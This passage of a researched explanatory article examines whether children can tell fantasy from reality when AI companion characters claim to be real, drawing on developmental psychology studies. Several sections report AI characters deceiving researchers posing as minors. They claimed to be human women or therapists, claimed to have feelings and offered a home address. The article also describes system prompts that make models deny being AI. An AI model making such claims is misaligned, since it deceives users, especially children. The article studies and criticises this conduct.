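# Can children and adolescents tell fantasy from reality when AI characters claim to be real?

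## AI characters and the ways they claim to be real

An AI character is a named persona, with a personality and often a backstory, that a language model plays in conversation. Some characters come from films, games or television. Others imitate living celebrities or fill a stock role, such as therapist, stepsister or boyfriend. Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that rates media for families, uses the closely related term "AI companion" in its *AI Risk Assessment* (2025), a review of the platform Character.AI. It applies the term to chatbots whose main purpose is to meet the user's social needs and which keep up a "relationship" over many conversations.

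AI characters often tell their users that they are real. A reality claim is a statement by an AI character that it is human, alive or conscious, that it has feelings or a physical location, or that its relationship with the user is genuine. Calling the statement a claim implies nothing about what the software believes. Whether a child takes such a statement as part of a story or as information depends on abilities that develop over many years. Long before machines could hold a conversation, psychologists were studying those abilities through pretend play, belief in Father Christmas and imaginary friends.

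### Who talks to AI characters

The best figures on the use of AI companions come from a Common Sense Media (2025) study of American teenagers aged 13 to 17. ParentsTogether Action's *Darling, Please Come Back Soon* (2025) cites its findings that 72 percent had tried one and 52 percent used them several times a month. Scientific American's *Teens Are Flocking to AI Chatbots. Is this Healthy?* adds from the same study that 33 percent had relationships or friendships with them.

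Younger children use AI chatbots too. A 2026 study by the psychologist Anne Maheux and colleagues found that 20 percent of preteens and 9 percent of children aged 8 and 9 use them, according to Children and Screens, an organisation that advises parents on digital media. These figures are not comparable with the 72 percent, because they include chatbots that are not companions, such as those that help with homework. Maheux also reports that 41 percent of the top social AI products children use are marketed for companionship. Together, the figures show heavy use in adolescence and some in middle childhood (ages 6 to 10), but they do not cover early childhood (ages 3 to 5).

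A minimum age is weak evidence of how old users are. In August 2025 Character.AI accepted users from 13 and relied on the birth date they typed in. A ParentsTogether Action researcher posing as a 12-year-old registered as 13, then told every character she was 12.

### How a language model plays a character

A language model is a program that has learned, from a very large amount of text, to produce a likely continuation of whatever text it receives. To make it play a character, someone writes a description, called a system prompt, and places it before the conversation, usually where the user cannot see it. In *Disclosure By Design*, Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues (2026) tested models with such prompts at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Some prompts stated only that the model was a woman called Jane, aged 20, while longer ones described personality and manner of speech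 in 200 words. On Character.AI, any user could write a similar description and publish the character. When ParentsTogether Action's researchers did so, their character went live at once, apparently without a safety review.

If a user asks Jane whether she is human, the model may answer yes without being told to lie, because that answer is consistent with the description of a young woman it was given. One model that Gausen and colleagues questioned replied as "Sarah", a "completely human friend" who loved make-up and romantic comedies. Operators may strengthen this tendency by instructing the model never to break character, because role-play users want a consistent character. Less scrupulous operators can go further and forbid the model to mention AI.

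The effect of each step can be measured. Gausen and colleagues asked six text models the identity question in 20 wordings under 35 system prompts, repeating each combination ten times. *RealityTest* (2026), a larger benchmark from the same institute, uses questions that members of the public wrote or spoke. It also includes a closer test of the six models that had most often disclosed that they were AI. The table gives the share of replies in which a model plainly acknowledged being an AI.

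| What the system prompt contains | Gausen and colleagues, six text models | *RealityTest*, six most forthcoming text and speech models |
|---|---|---|
| No character | almost 100% in most models | 75–91% |
| A character or role | under 50% in most models | 52–78% |
| A role and an order to stay in character | lower still | lower still |
| A role and an order to hide being an AI | below 1.5% | 3–27% |

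Both teams counted an evasive reply as a failure to disclose. One model, for example, answered that it did not really "identify" as anything. So when the disclosure rate is 40 percent, the other 60 percent of replies can include evasions as well as outright denials. The percentages also cover only models from spring 2026 or earlier.

AI models do not inevitably deny being AI. Across the 17 text models in *RealityTest*, the rate at which models disclosed that they were AI ranged from 8 to 92 percent. Training evidently matters a great deal, since even two OpenAI models differed widely, with GPT-4o at 13 percent and GPT-5.1 at 86. A quick fix through the system prompt works badly, however. Gausen and colleagues added a line telling the model always to disclose when asked, but the rate stayed below 25 percent when a contrary instruction was also present.

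AI characters may also fail to disclose that they are AI when they play professionals rather than friends or lovers. *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (2025) reports on models that were asked where their expertise came from. They mentioned being an AI in at least 99.8 percent of replies when they had no professional role, but in only 36.2 percent when they had one. Some models disclosed this 55 to 69 percentage points more often as a financial adviser than as a neurosurgeon, an odd difference that suggests nobody designed it.

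Gausen and colleagues conclude that a model should always identify itself when a user asks directly, and may otherwise stay in role. They acknowledge that this rule, which keeps role-play intact for people who want it, protects only those who think to ask. In *RealityTest*, participants read a scenario and wrote what they would say to find out whether they were dealing with a machine. Only 31 percent asked outright. Another 18 percent asked something personal, such as whether the other party was married, and 37 percent wrote nothing that explicitly tested for a machine. Neither project collected questions from children, who may ask less directly than these participants, or more bluntly.

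### Kinds of reality claim

The clearest examples come from adults who posed as minors. Common Sense Media tested Character.AI with help from Brainstorm, a mental health laboratory at Stanford, using accounts modelled on teenagers and adults. ParentsTogether Action and Heat Initiative invented five children aged 12 to 15, with hobbies and troubles, and posed as them on the same platform.

The simplest claim an AI character can make is that it is human. "Emma", 13, asked a character called Lesbian Hotline whether it was a real therapist. It replied that it was not a therapist but a real woman named Charlotte, and insisted that it was not AI. Another character, Autism Therapist, told her it was a real person with years of training and cited a degree in economics as support. Some characters claim to be a particular person, as those modelled on celebrities do almost by default.

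AI characters usually imply that they are alive by giving details that would be true only of a living creature. They rarely say outright, "I am as alive as you are". When a tester posing as a 14-year-old asked an AI companion whether it ever dreamed about them, it said it did, quite often.

AI characters also claim to have feelings. A character based on Gwen Stacy, from the Spider-Man stories, told "Amir", a supposed 14-year-old, that she had missed him and that her weekend would have been better with him in it. She also claimed to be physically present when she agreed to text him her address so that he could come over and watch a film. A companion claimed a genuine relationship with another supposed 14-year-old, agreeing that they were probably soulmates and describing their emotional connection as more intense than any it had felt before.

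A single reply can combine several of these. When a tester confessed to a crush, the companion said that everyone has unexpected feelings and added, without having been asked what it was, "It makes us… human."

The kinds of claims differ in how plainly false they are. No language model is a woman named Charlotte, and none has a home address. Philosophers disagree about whether a model could feel anything, so a confident "I missed you" is unsupported, whereas "I am human" is false. Claims about a relationship with the user are even harder to judge because they depend on what counts as a relationship. Gausen and colleagues distinguish between identity and role. By their rule, a model must answer "Are you a human?" truthfully but may say yes to "Are you my girlfriend?" because an AI can play that role.

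That rule is sensible when both parties know they are playing a game, but less comfortable when one of them is 13. The same words can be part of a story or meant sincerely. Gwen Stacy's offer of her address may be only an in-character statement, something said as part of a story or role. Emma's question to the therapist reads as sincere, meaning that she asked it to find out the truth. The character presented itself as a source of help, and nothing in the exchange marked it as a story, so a false answer is much harder to excuse as fiction. But a transcript does not always show whether a user's question was sincere, and a 12-year-old may not be sure either.

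### How often characters make such claims to minors

By every account, AI characters often claim to be real, though no one has properly measured how often. Common Sense Media found that companions on Character.AI clearly stated many times that they were not human. But every test account also had several exchanges in which companions claimed to be real, to have feelings or to do human things. A user could get both answers from the same platform, which is arguably more confusing than a consistent lie.

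Common Sense Media's *AI Companions Decoded* reports that the companion products tested routinely claimed to be real and to have emotions, consciousness and sentience, despite disclaimers. In August 2025, Common Sense Media (2025) said that Meta AI, then open to users from age 13, also regularly misled teenagers with claims of "realness" and pretended to be real people. Meta AI was less known as a companion, but it mattered because teenagers could come across it without looking for it in Instagram, WhatsApp and Facebook, where Common Sense Media also tested it.

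ParentsTogether Action came closest to counting how often AI characters claim to be real. Its researchers held a 15-minute conversation with each of 50 characters and continued with the 26 that were inventive and curious enough, spending about 50 hours in all. They logged 669 harmful replies and classed 173 of them as emotional manipulation and addiction. That category includes claims to be a real person, pleas for more time together and encouragement to lie to parents, but the researchers published no separate figure for each. Jenny Radesky, a paediatrician at the University of Michigan who advised them, wrote that almost every companion claimed to be real.

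These tests may be biased, because the testers were adults who chose characters likely to appeal to each child and sometimes steered towards sensitive topics, and both organisations campaign for keeping minors off these products. But that does not account for a character insisting that it is Charlotte, and the transcripts are public. The tests cannot show how many ordinary conversations between a real 14-year-old and a character contain a reality claim, or how often a sincere question gets a false answer. The laboratory studies measured rates but did not vary the user's age. An experiment could combine the two approaches cheaply by putting children's own questions to characters on accounts registered to minors.

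Since these tests, several laws have restricted such claims, and companies have changed their rules. The findings describe what young users met in 2025.

### What a child may mean by "real"

A child who says that a character is real may not be mistaken, because "real" has at least three relevant senses. It can mean that something exists or that it is genuine rather than a copy, as in "real leather." People talking about chatbots also very often use it to mean "human."

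In *Is it real?*, Louise Bunce and Paul Harris (2014) tested the first two senses separately. They showed 60 children aged 3 to 5 and 20 adults pairs of photographs: a television character, such as Bob the Builder, and a person dressed up as him. For each picture, they asked whether this was "the real" Bob the Builder (authenticity) and whether this Bob the Builder lived in the real world (existence). The television character is the authentic Bob but does not live in the real world, while the reverse is true of the person in costume.

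Age made no difference to scores on the authenticity questions. The younger children, whose average age was just over four, averaged 3.2 correct answers out of 4, and adults averaged 3.5. On the existence questions, the younger children averaged 1.5 correct answers, the older children (just over five) 2.6, and adults nearly 4. Fifteen percent of the younger group scored reliably above chance on existence, compared with 45 percent of the older group and 95 percent of adults.

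The children's errors are more informative than their scores. The most common mistake was to say that the cartoon lived in the real world and the man in the costume did not. Both judgments are wrong about existence but would be correct if the question had been about authenticity. When asked why a figure did or did not live in the real world, younger children also gave reasons that concerned authenticity, such as whether he had the proper tools or the right hat, and seldom mentioned that he was a cartoon. Bunce and Harris infer that many of them took the existence question to be about authenticity, either because they did not understand it or because existence did not come to mind.

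Children's everyday speech makes this plausible. For her doctoral thesis, *Children's understanding of distinctions between 'real' and 'not-real'*, Bunce (2007) interviewed mothers and had many of them keep diaries of how their children used the words "real", "really" and "pretend". She gathered 1,311 utterances from 181 children aged 2 to 7. Among the 2- and 3-year-olds, 81 percent of uses of "real" concerned authenticity and 16 percent existence; among those aged 4 to 7, the shares were 63 and 29 percent. Only 4 percent of uses of "pretend" concerned existence, while 75 percent contrasted a genuine thing with a make-believe one, as in offering a toy egg for breakfast. Most of the rest were commands to join a game.

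Talk about fantasy figures was more balanced, with 57 percent of uses of "real" about existence and 43 percent about authenticity. So children use the same word to ask whether Spider-Man exists and whether a particular Spider-Man is the real one. Bunce quotes an 8-year-old who used both senses when looking at a picture of Santa Claus. She said he was not the real Santa, since Santa does not show himself to people, but that "he is real because he comes at night".

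The word "real" is harder to apply to AI characters than to Bob the Builder. A character that imitates the American football player Patrick Mahomes, as one did in the ParentsTogether Action tests, exists in the sense that a program is running and answers back, which no cartoon can do. But it is neither the genuine Mahomes nor human. Gwen Stacy has no living original, so authenticity would mean something else for her, perhaps whether she talks and behaves like the Gwen of the films. A child who says "she's real" after an hour of conversation could be reporting correctly that something replied, judging that it was a good Gwen, or believing that a young woman was typing. Only the last is the error that worries parents. If the character says "Yes, I'm real", the child will take this as the answer to whichever question she had in mind: whether the character exists, is authentic, or is human.

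"Real" has several senses, so researchers who ask whether a chatbot is "real" and report the share of people who say yes are combining answers to different questions. Questions about one specific sense are better, such as whether a person is typing, whether the chatbot could come to your house, or whether it goes on thinking about you when the phone is off.

### Knowing, acting and feeling

Even a well-worded question tests only what a child will say. A child may classify a character correctly when asked, yet not act on that knowledge or have feelings that match it. Public arguments about AI companions often fail to distinguish between what children say, do and feel.

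Children may act on the difference between real and fictional characters better or worse than their answers suggest. Bunce gave children tasks that avoided the words "real" and "not-real" and had them choose suitable characters for certain roles, for example in a picture of a real-life fire. Children showed a better grasp of which characters were fictional in this task than when they had to sort the same kind of figures under the two labels. With an AI character, the opposite could easily happen. A 15-year-old might say without hesitation that it is software and still keep a secret because it asked her to.

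Teenagers' behaviour does not reliably show what they believe either. Children and Screens quotes Michael Robb, head of research at Common Sense Media, as saying that a third of teenagers who use AI companions have discussed something important or serious with one instead of a person. Some of them may have half believed it was a person, while others may have used it like a diary, knowing full well that it was an AI and preferring it for that reason.

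Children can know that a character is imaginary and still have real feelings about it. Bunce discusses an earlier experiment by Paul Harris and colleagues in which children imagined a creature inside a box, and some afterwards called it real. The experimenters wondered whether those children meant that their fear was real. Nina Vasan, the psychiatrist who directs the Stanford laboratory behind the 2025 tests, sees something similar in teenagers. She told Sanford (2025), in *Why AI companions and young people can make for a dangerous mix*, that children are not irrational and "they know the companions are fantasy", yet the companions really feel like friends. The American Academy of Child and Adolescent Psychiatry's fact sheet for parents, *AI Chatbots* (2026), warns, however, that some young users form strong attachments and begin to think of companions as real people.

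Vasan describes young users who know that an AI character isn't real but whose feelings don't match that knowledge, while the fact sheet can be read as saying that they lose the knowledge itself. Neither statement comes with data on what young users believe, and the statistics in circulation don't settle the question. Scientific American cautions parents against assuming that their child will know a chatbot is only an algorithm, and cites a Stanford study in which 90 percent of students using the companion app Replika thought it "humanlike". But Replika is humanlike by design, so a student can agree with that description and still know that no human is there.

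## How children tell real things from made-up ones

The fantasy–reality distinction is the ability to tell things and events that exist or could happen from those that are made up. The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget thought that children had no firm grasp of it until about age 12. Later researchers found that children have its simplest parts by age 3, although they still make some mistakes well into primary school. Woolley and Ghossainy (2013), in *Revisiting the Fantasy–Reality Distinction*, add that young children often refuse to believe in things that do exist, and that many of their mistakes are of this kind, which parents don't notice.

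### Thoughts and things

Before children can judge whether dragons exist, they have to understand that thinking of something does not make it present. David Estes, Henry Wellman and Jacqueline Woolley (1989) found that 3-year-olds can already tell a thought or mental image from the object it represents. They know that other people can see and touch a cup but not the idea of a cup. Sharon and Woolley (2004), in *Do monsters dream?*, mention related abilities at about the same age, such as talking about the difference between toys and the real thing.

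A child may know that her idea of a monster is only an idea and still face the harder question of whether monsters exist. To answer it, she needs information about the world that she can't get by examining her own mind and mostly has to learn from other people.

### Sorting monsters, knights and Santa Claus

Psychologists usually show a child pictures of figures and ask which are real and which are pretend. A child who doesn't know has to guess, and the guess is recorded as a belief. Sharon and Woolley therefore gave each child a tray for real figures, a tray for pretend figures and a third tray for figures the child was not sure about. They tested 64 children in groups whose average ages were 3 years 4 months, 4 years 3 months and 5 years 2 months.

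The table gives the share of each group that put a picture in the "real" tray. Blind guessing would produce about 33 percent.

| Picture | 3-year-olds | 4-year-olds | 5-year-olds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Child | 50% | 71% | 82% |
| Knight | 17% | 35% | 59% |
| Dinosaur | 33% | 29% | 64% |
| Santa Claus | 44% | 76% | 71% |
| Easter Bunny | 44% | 35% | 81% |
| Fairy | 50% | 41% | 52% |
| Monster | 39% | 29% | 24% |
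| Superman | 33% | 35% | 14% |
| Dragon | 27% | 18% | 27% |

Children sorted only 46 percent of all the pictures correctly. Their accuracy with real figures rose from 33 percent at age 3 to 74 percent at age 5, but with fantastical figures it rose only from 34 to 39 percent. The second average changed little because older children were less likely to believe in monsters and Superman but more likely to believe in Santa Claus and the Easter Bunny, the two figures adults try hardest to make children believe in.

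A wrong placement also doesn't always mean a wrong belief. Children used the "not sure" tray for about a fifth of the pictures. A third of the 3-year-olds were unsure about Santa, more than called him pretend. With only two trays, those unsure children would have had to call him real or pretend.

Sharon and Woolley also found that children who spend a lot of time in make-believe were better at telling real things from made-up ones. Those who scored high on a measure of fantasy play placed 54 percent of the pictures correctly, compared with 40 percent for the other children.

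In a second task, the same children answered twelve yes-or-no questions about each of six figures: a child, the basketball player Michael Jordan, Santa Claus, the Easter Bunny, a monster and a fairy. The questions asked whether each figure had certain human properties, which were physical, biological (does it sleep?), social (does it eat dinner with its family?) or mental. The 5-year-olds answered much as adults did, giving the two real people more properties of every kind than the four fantastical figures, even though most of them had put Santa and the Easter Bunny in the "real" tray. The 4-year-olds distinguished the two groups on social properties (2.6 out of 3 for real people, 1.5 for fantastical figures) and physical ones, but not reliably on biological or mental ones. The 3-year-olds did not consistently distinguish them on any kind of property. But when Sharon and Woolley regrouped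 the figures by each child's own sorting, children of every age gave more social properties to the figures they considered real than to the others (71 percent versus 50 percent).

Sharon and Woolley conclude that children may know how a fantastical figure differs from a person before they know that it is fantastical. In their account, children place such figures in a category between real and pretend, which later becomes the adult category of fantasy. A weakness of the task is that both real figures were human, while the monster and the Easter Bunny are not. A child who denies that the Easter Bunny eats dinner with its family may simply know that it is a rabbit. Asking the same questions about a living rabbit would have distinguished between the two explanations.

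Children go on refining the distinction after they start school. In *Seeing Is Believing*, Rosengren and Hickling (1994) showed conjuring tricks to 4- and 5-year-olds. Many 4-year-olds explained them as magic, whereas 5-year-olds tended to call them tricks. *In fairy tales fairies can disappear* (2011) compared children aged 3 to 5 and 6 to 9 with adults. The older children and the adults attributed more impossible abilities than unconventional habits to fantasy figures, and few of either to humans. The younger children did not yet treat impossibility as what distinguishes fantasy figures. Morison and Gardner (1978), whose work Woolley and Ghossainy discuss, studied children from kindergarten to sixth grade (age 11 or 12). The kindergarteners correctly classified 70 percent of the figures as real or fantasy, and scores kept rising through sixth grade.

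### The creature in the box

In a series of experiments, Paul Harris and colleagues (1991) tested whether children act on their knowledge that imaginary things are not real. They first asked 4- and 6-year-olds about imaginary things, including a witch chasing them. Half the children said they were afraid, although they could say that the witch was not real. *Emotion Regulation in Dyadic Pretend Play* (Galyer, 2003) describes what the team did next.

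Children sat across the room from two black boxes and pretended that one held a puppy and the other a monster. They could put a finger into each box or poke it with a stick. Most went to the puppy's box first. Some were wary and reached for the stick or hung back. Every child who was wary of only one box was wary of the monster's box.

But an adult was watching, so the children may have been playing along. In the last experiment, Harris and colleagues first let the children see that both boxes were empty. Half the children then pretended that one box contained a rabbit, and half that it contained a monster. The experimenter left the room. Children who went to look approached the box with the pretend creature sooner and more often than the other one, whether they had imagined a rabbit or a monster. Four children were afraid and begged the experimenter not to leave, though three of them had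 said a few minutes earlier that the monster was not real.

Psychologists have explained this behaviour in several ways. The children's knowledge may lapse, so that they come to think that imagining a creature can put it in the box. Fear or excitement could also make an imagined creature feel present, whatever the child believes. Harris and colleagues also proposed an explanation they called availability, in which a vividly imagined creature comes to mind so easily that its existence seems a little more likely. A child who thinks there is one chance in a hundred of finding a rabbit has good reason to lift the lid, because looking is easy.

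Golomb and Galasso (1995), in *Make-Believe and Reality*, proposed a simpler explanation, that the children were still playing. They repeated the procedure with nineteen 4-year-olds, but the experimenter ended the game by turning to another activity in the same room. Very few children then went near the boxes. In a second study, 75 children aged 3 and 4 went on a pretend picnic where they came upon a box with a creature in it. During the game, 38 percent of the 4-year-olds investigated, compared with 13 percent afterwards. Some children clung to the experimenter's skirt, and some said the monster had no teeth. Golomb and Galasso did not think any of this showed that the children had confused pretense with reality. But their first study changed the procedure in two ways, by ending the game and by keeping an adult in the room, and children may hesitate to open a stranger's box while she is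 there.

Johnson and Harris (1994) left children aged 3, 5 and 7 alone with a box in which they had imagined a fairy or an ice cream. Most children either ignored the boxes and insisted they were empty, or opened one and admitted having wondered whether the thing was inside. As Galyer notes, the children's answers gave no sign that they believed pretend things could turn into real ones. This counts against a lapse in their knowledge of what is real. Their wondering also counts against continued play as a complete explanation, because a child who is only playing has no need to wonder.

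In *Individual and developmental differences in children's understanding of the fantasy‐reality distinction*, Bourchier and Davis (2000) also found individual and age differences among 4- to 7-year-olds. The age differences disappeared when the children spent time alone with the boxes before the task. A child's behavior with a box therefore depends partly on what has just happened, so it is a poor measure of a fixed belief. In another of their experiments, recounted by Galyer, some children went to an opaque monster box before the other boxes, but this preference disappeared when the boxes were transparent.

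In a study by Galyer, 30 children aged 4 and 5 pretended that a monster or a kitten was in a box they had seen was empty. More than half asked Galyer to open the box, and more than half tried to open it themselves. Galyer then varied how uncertain the children were in a second study with a new group. Some children looked inside again, some were reminded that the creature was pretend, and others got no further information. Children left in doubt were significantly more likely to stop the game and check. Whether the creature was a monster or a kitten made no difference in either study.

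Fear therefore cannot explain most of the checking, though feelings evidently have some influence. Tomita, Kosaka and colleagues (2003), in *The Influences of the Situational Actuality, Recognition of Real Existence*, gave the box task to young children in Japan. What the children said about the monster was related to whether they believed it existed, while what they did when alone was related to how it made them feel. Live Science's *Fearful Kids Can't Separate Fantasy from Reality* describes a study that compared 80 children aged 4 to 6 who had severe night-time fears with 32 who did not. The fearful children were worse at telling fantasy from reality, but the comparison cannot establish whether the confusion caused the fear or the reverse.

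The "just in case" explanation fits the checking best. The child knows the box was empty but slightly suspects she may be wrong, so she looks. An article in the University of Texas magazine Life & Letters (2026) on Woolley's work describes children as "active investigators" of what is real, and looking in the box is a sensible way to investigate. *Thinking About Fantasy* (Woolley, 1997) argued that adults are not so different. People who know that *Psycho* is a film may still feel nervous the next time they take a shower.

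### Doubting too much

Children can make two kinds of error when judging what is real. Woolley and Ghossainy name them with terms from signal detection, the study of how people tell a signal from noise. A child who believes in Santa Claus commits a false alarm, while one who thinks that dinosaurs are pretend commits a miss. Researchers, parents and journalists have paid far more attention to false alarms, but 3-year-olds make misses too. In Sharon and Woolley's study, 61 percent of them put the picture of a knight in the "pretend" tray. It was the only picture on which that age group agreed more than chance would predict.

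Woolley and Ghossainy collect many cases in which children doubt things that are real or possible. When Shtulman and Carey (2007) asked whether improbable things could happen, such as a person drinking onion juice, only 22 percent of 4-year-olds' answers were yes, compared with 50 percent at age 5 and 65 percent at age 8. Cook and Sobel (2011) found that 4- and 6-year-olds often thought an unfamiliar but possible machine, which beeped when somebody entered the room, was make-believe. In an experiment by Woolley and Van Reet (2006), about 400 children aged 3 to 6 heard invented words. Some were told that doctors use "hercs" to make medicine, and others that fairies use them to make fairy dust. Children who heard the medical version were more likely to believe that hercs exist. Woolley told Medical Xpress (2006) that young children clearly "do not believe everything they hear".

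Woolley and Ghossainy attribute these mistakes to an "illusion of omniscience": young children overestimate how much they know, so they take not having heard of something as evidence that it isn't real. One child rejected the galah, an Australian cockatoo, saying, "I've never heard of them before; I doubt they exist." On this account, children learn as they grow up to recognize when their own experience is too narrow to settle a question, and to use other sources. This can make them more inclined to believe things for a time. When children were asked to guess whether rare animals existed, 4-year-olds with a consistent bias tended to say no, while 6-year-olds with a bias tended to say yes.

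Emotion also affects what children judge to be real. In a study by Carrick and Quas (2006), children tended to deny that frightening or angry scenes could happen, even when the scenes were realistic. They also tended to accept happy and neutral scenes as real, even fantastical ones. If the same holds for characters, children will doubt a friendly dragon less than a fierce one.

The argument has limits, some of which Woolley and Ghossainy acknowledge. They set out to collect evidence of scepticism and do not claim that misses are the more common error. In *Is it real or is it fiction?*, Martarelli and Mast (2013) timed the judgments of 3- to 8-year-olds and adults and reported the opposite tendency in children, a bias toward reality. Some apparent misses may also reflect the kind of misunderstanding of the word "real" that Bunce and Harris found. A child who says that dinosaurs are not real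 may mean that there are none left. When 3- to 5-year-olds said that most characters in realistic storybooks were not real, they were arguably right, since such characters are usually invented. They also denied, about 60 percent of the time, that anyone like the main character could exist, which is stronger evidence of scepticism.

Children's doubts also vary with what their community teaches. The anthropologist Margaret Mead (1932) reported that boys on Manus, in what is now Papua New Guinea, took no interest in the guardian ghosts their parents assigned them, although the adults believed in ghosts and obeyed them. Davoodi and Corriveau (2016), however, argue that religious stories that present miracles as real events make some children more willing to accept fantastical story figures as real. Most of the classification studies tested American children, so the ages they give are not universal.

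Young children tend to doubt what is unfamiliar and believe what the adults around them support. They could therefore either believe or doubt that an AI character is real, depending on who introduces it and how.

### Figures that never answered

The figures in these experiments were pictures, words, or imagined occupants of a closed box, and none of them replied to the child. The results therefore do not show that a child who knows a pictured dragon is made up would also know this about an AI dragon that converses, remembers her name and asks about her day. Children most often doubt that something is real because they have never met one, and a child who has talked with the dragon no longer has that reason.

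Apparent evidence can quickly overturn a child's doubts. Eugene Subbotsky (1993) told children about a magic table that brought toy animals to life. Most were sceptical until the animals moved, pulled by a hidden magnet, and then they believed. Conversation with an AI character might have the same effect. Even the 3-year-olds in Sharon and Woolley's study associated social properties with being real, and an AI character can talk at length about social experiences such as a family dinner. The 4-year-olds did not reliably deny that fantastical figures have a mental life, and a talking character readily appears to have one.

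Jesse Bering and Becky Parker (2006) came closest to testing a figure that communicates. They told children that an invisible "Princess Alice" would send a sign if they chose wrongly, then asked them to guess which of two boxes hid a ball. Then a picture fell to the ground or the lights flickered. Children treated such events as messages only from about age 7. Younger children had to work out that a falling picture meant something, which they would not have to do with a character that speaks in sentences, so the result does not show that they are safer with such a character.

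Older children face a different difficulty. Most 12-year-olds easily reject a dragon because they know dragons are impossible. But the character that called itself Charlotte claimed nothing impossible, since some real women named Charlotte do answer helplines. A child who knows that such women exist still cannot tell from that whether this Charlotte is one of them.

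## Believing what one is told about unseen beings

An AI character that says "I am real" is giving testimony about itself. Testimony is what others tell us, when we rely on it to believe something we have not seen ourselves. A child cannot see for herself what the character is, so she has to decide whether to believe what it says.

Children learn many things from what other people tell them, including who their biological parents are, what things are called and what happened in ancient Egypt. Harvard Gazette's *Monsters, tooth fairies, God, and germs!* (2004) reports that Paul Harris, the psychologist behind the experiments with pretend creatures in boxes, estimated that 99 percent of what children learn at school comes from such testimony. Children also rely on it to believe in things they haven't seen, such as germs and oxygen.

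### Whom children believe

Children trust some speakers more than others. Harris, Melissa Koenig and Fabrice Clément showed 3- and 4-year-olds two speakers (people in one version, puppets in another). One named a shoe, a cup and a spoon correctly, and the other named them incorrectly. The reliable speaker then called an obscure piece of hardware a "modi", the unreliable one called it a "toma", and most children decided it was a modi. Psychologists call this selective trust, and according to the Harvard Gazette, it was clearer in the 4-year-olds.

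This experiment tests which of two speakers a child prefers, but a child alone with an AI character hears only one and must decide whether to believe it. *Epistemology for Beginners*, a study of 2- to 5-year-olds, notes that before age 4 or 5, children often fail to remember, interpret and reject false statements properly, even though they already understand what falsity is. It suggests that they trust speakers to be right, and so reinterpret a false statement as a true one.

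Even so, Lane and Harris (2014) point out that young children compare what they hear with what they perceive and often reject claims that don't match. Lane and Harris find it puzzling that people still come to believe in invisible germs and a round Earth.

A child who agrees with a speaker may also just be going along. In *The Quest for Truth*, a study of how children respond to surprising claims, 43 percent of the children who tested a claim and found it false still endorsed it with one type of experimenter, and 29 percent did with another. So a child who says "yes, she's real" to an adult, or to the character itself, may not believe it.

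### Germs, God and the Tooth Fairy

*Imagination and Testimony in the Child's Construction of Reality* (Harris, Abarbanell and colleagues, 2007) reports four experiments on beings and things that children know about only from what others tell them. Children were confident that germs and oxygen exist, and also that special beings such as Santa Claus and God do. Harris told the Gazette that 4- and 5-year-olds readily accepted germs and oxygen, though they admitted they had no idea what germs look like. Children were somewhat less certain about God and the Tooth Fairy, and they rejected mermaids and monsters.

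One reason children believe in germs more confidently than in the Tooth Fairy may be that germs are a more useful idea, since the Tooth Fairy explains little beyond a coin under a pillow. Lane and Shafto (2017) note that by age three and a half, children often explain an illness by contact with germs, and that by four or five they often predict that a person who touches germs will fall ill.

How adults talk probably matters too. A parent who says "wash your hands, they're covered in germs" takes the existence of germs for granted, whereas adults say that they believe in Santa Claus. Harris has suggested that children notice this difference and conclude that Santa's existence is open to question. *Beliefs about Unobservable Scientific and Religious Entities* offers some support. In 25 American families, both parents and their 5- to 7-year-olds were more confident about scientific entities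 than religious ones, and the researchers think that children pick up this difference in confidence from subtle cues in their parents' speech.

### When "it's real" makes a child suspicious

If Harris is right, children might doubt a character that insists it is real, since people rarely need to say that something is real. In an experiment by Woolley, Ma and Lopez-Mobilia (2011), children heard adults discuss unfamiliar animals. When the adults said only that the animal was real and that they believed in it, 9-year-olds were less likely to believe it was real than when the adults mentioned it in passing, in a story about a trip to Africa. Younger children made no such distinction.

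But the adults who declared their belief also said nothing else about the animal. In *Real or Not?*, Dore, Jaswal and Lillard (2015) tested whether the declaration or the lack of detail had made the children doubt. In each of three experiments, 15 to 17 nine-year-olds watched videos of two women talking about invented things such as "kita" and "cusk". The children judged whether each thing was real and how sure they were. Over four conversations, scores could range from −12 (very sure that none was real) to +12 (very sure that all were).

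| Experiment | Speakers said "it's real, I believe in it" | Speakers made no such statement |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The declarations came with no details | −4.9 | 0.8 |
| 2. Both kinds of conversation gave details | 3.5 | 2.8 |
| 3. Static drowned out the details that came with the declarations | 0.6 | 5.2 |

Once the women said where kita came from and what it was made of, their declarations no longer made the children less likely to believe in it. In the third experiment, the children could see the women say more but couldn't hear what they said. They still believed more than the children in the first experiment, who had heard nearly the same words. Dore and colleagues conclude that children doubt a speaker who has nothing to add. They suggest this could be because liars may struggle to invent convincing details on the spot.

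A language model can easily supply such details. Both "Charlotte" and the Autism Therapist backed up their claims with personal details, which could remove the cue that makes a 9-year-old suspicious. However, the groups were small, and extra detail mostly moved children from doubt to uncertainty. Only the 5.2 was reliably above zero. The women were also talking about kita, and a child may judge differently when a speaker claims that she herself is real.

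### The Candy Witch

Researchers can't control what families say about Santa Claus, so Jacqueline Woolley, Elizabeth Boerger and Arthur Markman (2004) invented a being that no child had heard of. In the week before Halloween, two experimenters visited a childcare centre on separate days and told children aged 3 to 5 about the Candy Witch. In the script, which Museum of Hoaxes' *The Candy Witch* reproduces, the speaker admitted, "I have never seen the Candy Witch", but showed a picture of a doll. The witch was nice and lived on sweets. On Halloween night she visited children who would rather have a toy than the sweets they had collected, but only if their parents telephoned her first.

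California Baptist University's *Do you believe in the Candy Witch?* describes how some parents also read their children a story about the witch. In some homes, the parents then staged a visit from her by taking the sweets during the night and leaving a new toy.

After Halloween, most children said the Candy Witch was real, though some never accepted her and others were unsure. Among children who had received a visit, the older group (older 4-year-olds and 5-year-olds) believed more strongly than the younger one. The visit strengthened belief only among the older children. Woolley and her colleagues think the older children were better able to infer from the missing sweets and new toy that somebody had come. The result fits Woolley and Ghossainy's view that children can become more willing to believe for a time as they get older.

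Children who believed in Santa Claus and the Easter Bunny were more likely to believe in the Candy Witch. Believing in one made-up being may have made another seem more plausible, or some children may be more inclined to believe in general.

Testimony was less persuasive in another experiment with the invisible Princess Alice, in which adults simply told children that she was magical and present in the room. Eleven of the 23 children said they believed in her, 5 were unsure and 7 did not. Those who said they believed were not significantly more likely to explore the spot where she was supposed to be. In *The child's pantheon*, Kapitány, Nelson and colleagues (2020) compare this experiment with the Candy Witch and attribute the witch's greater success to what families had to do for her, such as saving the sweets and making the telephone call. That is plausible, but the experiments also differed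 in other ways. For instance, the promise of a new toy gave children a reason to want the witch to exist.

### Santa Claus and the Tooth Fairy

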